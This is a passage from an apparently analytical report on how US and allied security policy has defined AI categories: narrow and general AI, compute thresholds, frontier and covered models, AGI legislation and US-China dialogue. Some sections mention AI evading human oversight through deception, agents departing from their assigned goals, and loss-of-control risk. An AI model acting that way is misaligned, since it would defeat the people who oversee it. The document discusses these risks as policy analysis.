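In April 2023 the centre issued an updated version, *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning*, in which Abail, Nadadur and colleagues (2023) added a box on ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E but kept the sentence about one task with the same three examples. They wrote that the gap between narrow and general AI was shrinking, though "real AGI" was not foreseeable in the near future. They also dropped a sentence from 2020 about systems being unable to apply their learning beyond one domain. They defined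 AGI as applications that can move between domains and apply their intelligence more broadly. ChatGPT could already move from medicine to poetry to programming, so a reader could have used this definition to argue that it was AGI.

Two months later, *What policymakers need to know about artificial intelligence* (Frana, 2023), an Atlantic Council brief, listed chatbots among the common kinds of narrow AI. Frana wrote that every machine intelligence people met in daily life was limited to specific tasks and domains, and he thought a versatile, human-like AI unlikely before 2050. He drew partly on the history of expert systems, which became more specialised as they multiplied. Language models had become less specialised, and Frana himself called the technology behind them flexible. His observation that these programs did not act on their own was a better argument against an imminent takeover,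 but a passive system can still perform a very wide range of tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (2023), by the futures research group the Millennium Project, has a similar tension in a single paragraph. It describes existing AI as software with a single specific purpose, then adds that people are creating "generalist agents" that can perform several functions but are less general and creative than AGI. The Millennium Project evidently saw that something lay between narrow and general AI, yet it still listed only three categories: narrow, general and super.

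*Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction for Policymakers*, an October 2024 study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, put all AI systems, including ChatGPT, in the narrow category (Mittelsteadt 2024). Mittelsteadt wrote that they could do one or a few tasks well but nothing outside their training. This was inconsistent with the rest of his argument, because he also described foundation models as adaptable to a wide range of uses and said that more general-purpose systems were emerging. He told policymakers to take AGI seriously even if they thought it impossible, and complained that officials had missed the breadth of AI by treating it as a technical specialty. In late 2022, for example, a member of a national AI task force had not heard that image generators were upsetting artists.

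Others concluded that the models had reached general AI, or nearly had. For *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4. The tasks included writing code to draw a unicorn and explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They judged that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete version of AGI, though they listed weaknesses in planning and in learning from experience. Readers had reason for caution, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version. Still, the range of tasks was hard to reconcile with the description of narrow AI as doing "one task".

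Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who had briefed JASON in 2016, went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, because they could handle a vast range of topics and tasks, work in many languages and follow new instructions. By this reasoning, a system can be general even if it does many things badly. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but was already a general-purpose machine.

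These writers largely agreed on what the models could do. Frana and Mittelsteadt called them "narrow" because they fell short of people, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called them "general" because they had so many uses. Each side had a sound reason to reject the other's label, but that reason was not enough to justify its own.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Policymaker's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a one-page introduction for new members of Congress, puts a category between narrow AI and AGI. It reserves "narrow" for systems such as AlphaFold. "General-purpose AI" covers systems that can solve a wide array of tasks across domains "without being specifically designed for them", and the guide's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o. To count as AGI, a system must outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks. GPT-3 would fit the middle category, although it was much weaker than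 GPT-4o. By 2025, governments and companies were using several similar terms in their own rules and policies.

### Surprise and slow revision

Most AI researchers didn't foresee GPT-3, so it would be unfair to blame the defence writers of 2016 to 2019 for missing it. Even in 2020, some specialists argued that increasing hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward" for tests such as LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues quoted this view before reporting GPT-3's large improvement on that test. The engineers who built large language models had themselves described the AI systems of the time as narrow. On this evidence, the old line between narrow and general AI mostly reflected what the field believed.

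Surprise is a weaker excuse after 2020, because the GPT-3 paper was public and Stanford's annual survey had drawn attention to its main result by March 2021. A lack of information can't explain why a 2023 factsheet covers ChatGPT and still describes each application as having one task. Part of the cause was that people updating a document tend to add a paragraph about the latest product and leave the definitions alone. The Congressional Research Service, for example, had left its forecast of "many decades" in edition after edition.

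Having only two categories made it easier to miss the mistake of calling ChatGPT narrow. An editor who asked whether it was general AI would have found plenty of errors and answered no. That left "narrow", and nothing prompted the editor to check whether the system fitted that description. If the factsheets had included a third category, the editor would have had to ask how many kinds of work ChatGPT could do. The distinction between narrow and general AI helped to delay the correction by several years, though it did not cause the surprise.

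### The agents of late 2026

In 2020 Brown and colleagues suggested that useful language systems might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. The leading models of late 2026 work this way. A user gives the model a goal, and it plans the steps, searches the web, writes and runs software, checks the results and tries again, often for hours. It may also hand parts of the job to other copies of itself. Companies train models for this by rewarding them for completed work as well as for good answers.

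None of the four definitions of narrow AI comes close to describing such an agent. The definitions of general AI now differ on whether it qualifies. These agents are general by the CNAS wording. They also have a strong claim under the Congressional Research Service's wording, because they perform at or above human level across a broad range of tasks, including advanced mathematics and much professional programming. The National Science and Technology Council's standard is harder to meet, because it requires the "full range of cognitive tasks" and these models' abilities are still uneven. JASON's "any task that a human might do" is harder again, because it includes physical work.

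The remaining disagreement is about goals. An agent chooses many intermediate goals for itself, such as repairing a program before using it, but a person normally sets the final one. This would count against calling the agent AGI under JASON's criterion of independent goals, but in favour under the Millennium Project's definition of AGI as a system "whose goals are set by humans". For a security official, whether an agent keeps to the goal it was given matters more than whether it counts as AGI. An agent able to work unsupervised for hours has many more opportunities to depart from its goal than GPT-3 had.

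## What categories did security policy adopt for language models, and do they work better?

Governments needed rules for systems like ChatGPT before anyone had settled whether such systems were narrow or general. From 2023 officials mostly stopped using those two words for the strongest models and created new categories based on how many kinds of work a model can do, how much computing power went into it, what it produces or how well it performs at dangerous tasks. These categories work better than the old pair in one important way, because they can cover a broad system that falls short of human ability. But each is based on a different property, so the models that need attention under one category are often not the same as those under another.

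President Biden introduced the first of these categories, the "dual-use foundation model", in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, usually with the correct answers taken from the data itself, as happens when a language model trains on text. It had to contain at least tens of billions of weights and be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". It also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health.

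The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first two were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Defence writers had usually treated loss of control as a worry about general AI and set it aside. The order listed it as something a language model might make possible, whether or not the model matched people at everything else. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from its dangerous abilities, which was sensible because people often find ways around safeguards.

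The definition was hard to apply in advance because a company can't know how well a model will perform at dangerous tasks until it has built and tested the model. But the order also required companies to report on planned training, so the order set a provisional threshold that the Secretary of Commerce could later replace. Companies had to report any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports had to cover the training, the protection of the model's weights against theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

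President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California used the same number in SB 53, an AI safety law signed that September. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### How a compute threshold works

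An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. Engineers estimate the number of operations *C* needed to train a language model from its number of weights *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training text:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The 6 comes from the training procedure. For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Back-propagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes about four more operations per weight. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens:

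6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

GPT-3's training therefore used about 1/300 of the operations set as the order's main threshold. A model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the weights used. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes, so companies have to count those operations separately.

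The order set a second threshold for computing clusters. Owners had to report any cluster in one data centre that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would take just under 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40% of that speed, the same work would take about a month.

Computing power is a crude measure, but it has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the time they ran. A model can't lower the figure by underperforming in a test. Universities and small companies can tell at once that a compute threshold doesn't apply to them, and nobody has to agree on a definition of intelligence. Officials can use the threshold as a cheap first filter to choose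 the few models that deserve expensive testing, but not to determine which models are dangerous.

### Frontier, general-purpose and generative

A year after the order, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used a category without a numerical threshold. It defined a "frontier AI model" as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The category combines breadth with rank, and officials never have to update it as models improve, because rank is relative to other current systems.

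Rank is useful for choosing which models to test before release, since the newest and strongest are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. It's a poor guide to danger, because a model can lose its rank without becoming less dangerous. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 and clearly wasn't by 2024. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a rival releases a better one, and by then more people may have copies of it.

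The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts models mainly by breadth. A "general-purpose AI model" is one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can add a model that used less computing power. But the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to banks and to a defence ministry still has duties under the Act because of its civilian customers, but the ministry's own targeting or planning system is exempt.

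The Pentagon used a different term, "generative AI". In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to look for military uses of the technology and recommend ways to manage its risks. She said that by that November the department had found more than 180 possible uses. Executive Order 14110 defined generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content such as text, images or video, so whether a model belongs in this category depends on the kind of output it produces.

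That was reasonable for the problems of 2023, when officers might paste secrets into a public chatbot or believe a fluent answer it had made up. But the category groups a program that draws cartoons with one that writes attack code. It also fits agents badly, because an agent's actions matter most, such as deleting files, sending messages or running other software. The department closed the task force in December 2024 and replaced it with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to speed up adoption.

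### The covered frontier model

The newest federal category, the "covered frontier model", depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. In *Executive Order 14409*, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to qualify, after consulting other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the category as based on cyber capabilities. In its reports from 2018 to 2020, the Service had told Congress that every existing system was narrow.

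Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies, and give officials access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

The order doesn't require a covered model to be broad, despite the word "frontier". A program that could only break into computers might qualify, while a model that was expert in designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not. The category is well suited to the order's main purpose of protecting networks, but it can't serve as a general list of dangerous models.

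Companies also had trouble finding out where the threshold was. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned clients of greater uncertainty about what counts as a covered frontier model, and expected customers and officials to press developers to join the voluntary programme. The framework was ready by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part.

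If the test questions were public, developers could train their models on the answers, and hostile governments would learn which attacks the NSA considers hard. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they apply less strongly to a description of the framework or the number of models it has covered. Without such information, nobody outside the programme can judge whether the category includes the right models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on evidence they can verify, not on faith in institutions alone.

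### Trying the categories on three models

To show the differences, the table applies each category to GPT-3 and two invented models. One is a specialised system, trained on genetic data with 10²⁴ operations, that is very good at designing viruses. The other is a large, broad model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that is expert at hacking.

| Category | Sorts by | GPT-3 | Virus designer | Broad model, expert at hacking |
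|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Breadth, size and danger | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting threshold (2023) | Computing power | No | Yes | No |
| Generative AI (2023) | Kind of output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI model (2024) | Breadth and rank | Only around 2020 | No | Yes |
| Systemic risk, EU (2024) | Breadth and computing power | No | No | Presumed |
| Covered frontier model (2026) | Hacking ability | No | No | Probably |

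The virus designer is the most worrying result. "Generative AI" includes it, but also includes programs that write poems. Of the other categories, only the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological data covers it, and that order is no longer in force. The rest cover only models that are broad or good at hacking. People who wrote about narrow AI before 2022 might at least have included it. Officials who replace "narrow" with "frontier" can therefore overlook specialised systems, much as their predecessors overlooked general ones.

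The broad model causes the opposite problem, because almost every category includes it. The exception is the 10²⁶ threshold, which the White House had chosen to cover models of this kind.

### Below 10²⁶

By late 2026 companies had released many strong models below that threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. An Anthropic employee clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum discussion of the figures, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Regulators relying on the 2023 threshold alone would have missed much of what they wanted to see.

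The main cause is that engineers keep getting the same ability from less computing. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time for efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, a model as able as one that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed only about 2 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. A fixed threshold then misses efficient new models and still covers older, less efficient ones. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, but updating them still means changing the law each time.

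Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between computing power and ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. Yet o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability, while GPT-4o scored 127, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. A regulator who counted only the operations in the first stage might have treated the two as the same model.

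Thresholds still have some use after the disclosure. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the forum discussion, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and thought the important question was how much computing the most dangerous abilities need. He estimated that new training methods had made computing about three times as effective. On that estimate, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with the old methods would take 10²⁶ with the new ones, which is exactly the threshold. California's rules also apply to developers, so a company with a single model over the threshold is still a frontier developer, whatever the size of its other models. The disclosure is a bigger problem for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a country or company could do more with a cluster small enough to escape notice.

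OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that each company commit not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. It falls when a company uses more computing or finds a better method, so a limit based on loss accounts for better methods, whereas a fixed limit on the number of operations allows better models as methods improve.

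Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that reinforcement learning doesn't affect loss. A company at its limit would therefore have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to look for better training methods. So loss works better than computing power for comparing models after their first stage of training, but it would not have separated o3 from GPT-4o either.

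Compute thresholds failed in 2026 as a definition of the frontier, a purpose they were never suited to. They are still useful if governments treat them as a filter, lower them when methods improve and can add individual models that fall below them, as the European Commission can.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to sort models by danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the largest AI developers, describes how companies do this in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Some companies specify in advance which abilities would worry them, such as helping people attack others with particular weapons, and decide how the test results will affect the model's development and release. In one kind of test, novices carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps in making a biological weapon, some with access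 to the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. Unlike a biology exam, this measures how much the model helps real people.

Such tests are slow and expensive, and a failure is difficult to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play. Rules based on capabilities depend on these tests, so inaccurate tests make the category unreliable.

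Progress has made this harder. To justify releasing a model, a company wants an upper limit on the model's abilities, and a test can provide one only if the model fails at something. Once models pass every test in a field, testers can't tell how much more the models could do. The forum essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring models on previously unsolved problems instead. That works fairly well in mathematics, where people can check a proof. It would be dangerous to test whether a model can design an unprecedented pathogen this way, because the model would pass by designing one.

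Tests also require a model that already exists, whereas a compute threshold can apply to a training run that a company is still planning. A government therefore needs to use computing power to decide when to look more closely and test results to decide whether to act.

### One model and many military jobs

The Pentagon's older guidance assumed that each job would have its own system. In his 2020 guide for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Allen wrote that training data generally had to match the real operational data "very, very closely". He explained that no number of consumer loan applications would help a department build a better autopilot.

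A language model reverses much of this. Its developer has already trained it, on data that the department did not choose and usually can't inspect. One office can give the model instructions and relevant documents to summarise maintenance reports, while another uses the same model to write software. The 2024 memorandum said that a "shared, multi-purpose AI capability" might do many jobs better than the separate tools agencies had used before, but that agencies would have to reorganise themselves and their information to benefit.

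Testing then has to happen at two levels. The memorandum assigned the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to act autonomously. The Energy Department took responsibility for nuclear risks, and other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields. These tests concern the model itself, so every office that uses it can benefit from the results.

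They don't show whether the model does a particular job well. A model that summarises newspaper articles accurately may misread a maintenance report full of abbreviations. Allen's advice still applies, but to the test data instead of the training data, so an office should try the model on reports like its own before relying on it. If an image classifier confuses two kinds of truck, the mistake stays in one program, whereas a flaw in a shared model can appear in hundreds of offices at once, though a single correction can also reach all of them.

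The department's purchases since 2025 have made these questions urgent. In June and July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and described them as "frontier AI" companies. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

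Thirty days is very little time to repeat the tests for every use of a model. Early access under the June 2026 order could let officials start up to a month earlier, but the order directs them to measure how well a model can hack. Those results would be little help to a supply officer who needs to know whether the model can count spare parts.

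## How did AGI and superintelligence return to security policy, and who still wants them left out?

Officials designed the model categories of 2023 to 2026 for systems that companies had built or were about to build. From late 2024, advisers to Congress and several think tanks also planned for AI that nobody had built yet, which they called AGI.

In a report of 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The top one was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. Less than eight years earlier, JASON had told the Pentagon to keep its AGI research portfolio modest.

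The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part describes general AI, and the second is close to superintelligence. A programme could achieve the first and still be far from the second, so Congress would have had trouble telling whether the programme it funded had succeeded. The Manhattan Project's physicists, by contrast, knew what they were trying to build and confirmed with one test that it worked.

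The commission also offered little evidence that China was running such a race, though its argument did not strictly need much. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, even a modest chance that China gets there first is worth guarding against. But a crash programme would also give China a reason to start its own. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, it described Washington as eager to outcompete China and unwilling to regulate AI much, and a spending programme was consistent with both attitudes.

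### Five problems and a threat of sabotage

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, took a more cautious line in February 2025. They did not forecast when AGI would arrive. They asked what the government would have to worry about if it did, and Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, took the answer to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 25 March. The five problems are:

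- "wonder weapons", meaning a sudden and decisive military advantage, such as a cyber attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate;
- slower shifts in power between countries, for example through economic growth;
- non-experts who become able to make weapons of mass destruction;
- artificial entities with enough agency of their own to act against people's wishes;
- instability, as governments react to what they think a rival is about to achieve.

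Trying to solve one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that hurries to get the wonder weapon first will frighten its rivals and leave its engineers less time to make the system controllable. The last problem is unusual because it doesn't require AGI to be close, or even possible. A government may act rashly because it wrongly believes its rival is a year from AGI.

Mitre opened by asking the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. It would need to be good at programming and easy to copy, but it would not have to be AGI.

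*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, appeared in the same month. Its best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. The three argued that a country that built a superintelligence could dominate the others if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so its rivals would have a strong motive to stop the project. Rivals would also be able to stop it, because large AI projects are vulnerable to spying, to cyber attacks that spoil a training run and, as a last resort, to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to pursue superintelligence. The three denied calling for attacks on other countries' facilities. They said they were describing a situation that might soon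 exist anyway and suggesting how to keep it stable.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that racing is a mistake and regards deterrence as promising, but argues that it has limits. Threats of sabotage can escalate into war. They can slow the most advanced projects for a time but are unlikely to halt AI progress for good. And if companies make their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that would be dangerously unstable.

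Deterrence also depends on each side knowing what will provoke the other. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look from outside like one that leads to a better chatbot. As engineers get more ability from less computing power, rivals have fewer giant data centres to watch. Deterrence therefore requires an agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable AI, and the old distinction between "narrow" and "general" AI does not help to draw one.

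By this time AGI had become an ordinary subject for security researchers. RAND set up a *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* and in September 2025 published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025), a set of papers commissioned with Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors considered whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be more dangerous than what followed. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This wasn't a forecast that either would arrive that soon. But earlier talk of "decades" had given officials nothing to prepare for, while a possibility within five years falls inside an ordinary defence budget plan.

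### What Congress wrote into law

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (U.S. Senate, 2025), that would require the Pentagon's leaders to study AGI. It defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and distinguished them from narrow systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains. This standard was easier to meet than the White House's in 2016, because a system needed only the potential to match humans, and only on most tasks rather than the full range. The bill kept the older contrast with narrow AI and the gap between the two categories.

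Congress put a version of the committee into the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), drops the definition of AGI and Rounds's title, and names the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and most of the services' second-in-command officers are members. The secretary of defense had until 1 April 2026 to set it up, and it must meet at least every three months.

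Its first duty is to form a "proactive policy" for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. The committee must also:

- study which technologies could lead to AGI, starting with frontier models and agents and including brain-inspired computing and new chip designs;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and work out defences against their use of it;
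- examine how advanced AI would affect commanders, including people's ability to override it.

Rounds had wanted the committee to plan how the Pentagon would adopt AGI, with purchase commitments and loan guarantees among the ways to pay for it. Congress left those out and added the passage on human override and guardrails to keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical".

Journalists and lawyers filled in the missing definition of AGI differently. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition of AGI as AI that can match people at any task. Lawfare noted that the term was undefined and described AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking. A system might be able to automate most of those jobs years before it could match people at every task.

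The omission does less harm than it seems, because the committee's first duty covers anything beyond existing AI, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. That includes broad systems with less than human skill, which the two categories leave out. The phrase "any existing" is ambiguous, though. If it refers to December 2025, the committee is already responsible for the leading models of late 2026. If it refers to the day of each meeting, the committee is always responsible for the next generation and never for the current one. The second reading would not leave current models without oversight, because a different section of the act deals with assessing the models the department buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

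Congress reused the broad definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 238 of the 2018 act, which does not distinguish between narrow and general AI. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Its legal basis expires at the end of that year, even though it must look across "multiple time horizons".

Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina sought a permanent change in June with *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026), which he offered for the 2027 defence bill. It would rewrite section 238 itself and add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The Pentagon would hold war games about AGI, plan for emergencies and protect model weights from foreign spies. It would also teach every general and admiral about the likely course of AGI and the problems of AI safety and control. In 2019 General Shanahan had to deny that the department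 kept an AGI in a basement laboratory. The amendment would require the department to assess whether to build AGI itself, in a centralised and highly secure project.

Harrigan defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains. His examples were chemical, biological and nuclear applications, cyber attack, autonomy, persuasion, research and self-improvement, whereas the older documents had mentioned office skills and games. He also wanted the department to write its own definitions for several tiers of AGI. This would have turned "AGI" into a list of dangerous abilities, which is much closer to what a ministry needs to know. A system expert only at designing viruses would still not have counted as AGI, because the definition requires breadth.

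An amendment offered to the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor, doesn't automatically become part of a bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The Senate committee's version includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI based on human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of both technologies, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

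### Renaming AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of a new era. The order brought superintelligence into official language, but with a new meaning. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes spam filters.

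| Document | How it defines the term |
|---|---|
| US-China commission, 2024 | AGI: at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and better than the sharpest minds at every task |
| Rounds's bill, 2025 | AGI: potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks |
| Defence act for 2026 | AGI: no definition |
| Harrigan's amendment, 2026 | AGI: matches or exceeds human experts in many domains, including weapons, cyber attack and self-improvement |
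| Executive order, September 2026 | Super Intelligence: everything the law calls AI |

The White House argued that the old name no longer adequately described systems that do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. That complaint is fair for the strongest models, but the order also gives the new name to the weakest, which leaves officials without a separate word for a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Analysts can no longer tell whether anyone in government is thinking about such systems by counting how often "superintelligence" appears in federal documents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A narrower definition could fix some of these problems.

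The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November and said that the mission and existing programmes would not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a large language model at or near superintelligence, which would restore the older meaning. Giella also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, a term that covers even spam filters under the order's definition.

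In a September article for Nextgov, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents had worked in the Defense Department or still did. People who worry about this risk may be more willing to answer such a survey, so it is weak evidence about officials in general. But it does show that the concern had supporters inside the Defense Department, whose advisers had once called it uninformed.

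### What the United States and China agreed

Four days before the renaming order, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "SI". The Chinese government published almost the same two sentences with "AI" in place of "SI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

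Both governments put the dialogue and the channel in writing, with the next exchange due in November. Neither published text makes them talks about superintelligence in the usual sense. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A stolen model, an AI agent loose on the internet and a faulty targeting system would all seem to qualify, but they would need different officials and very different response times. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

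The agreement on military AI is less solid. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. After returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on the 20th that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

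Bessent's wording contains two different promises. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, but the second probably wouldn't. The scope also depends on whether "SI" has the meaning in Trump's order, which would include a great many weapons already in service, or means a machine far more able than people, which neither army owns. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers one specific decision and applies to any kind of AI.

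### The present case for leaving AGI out

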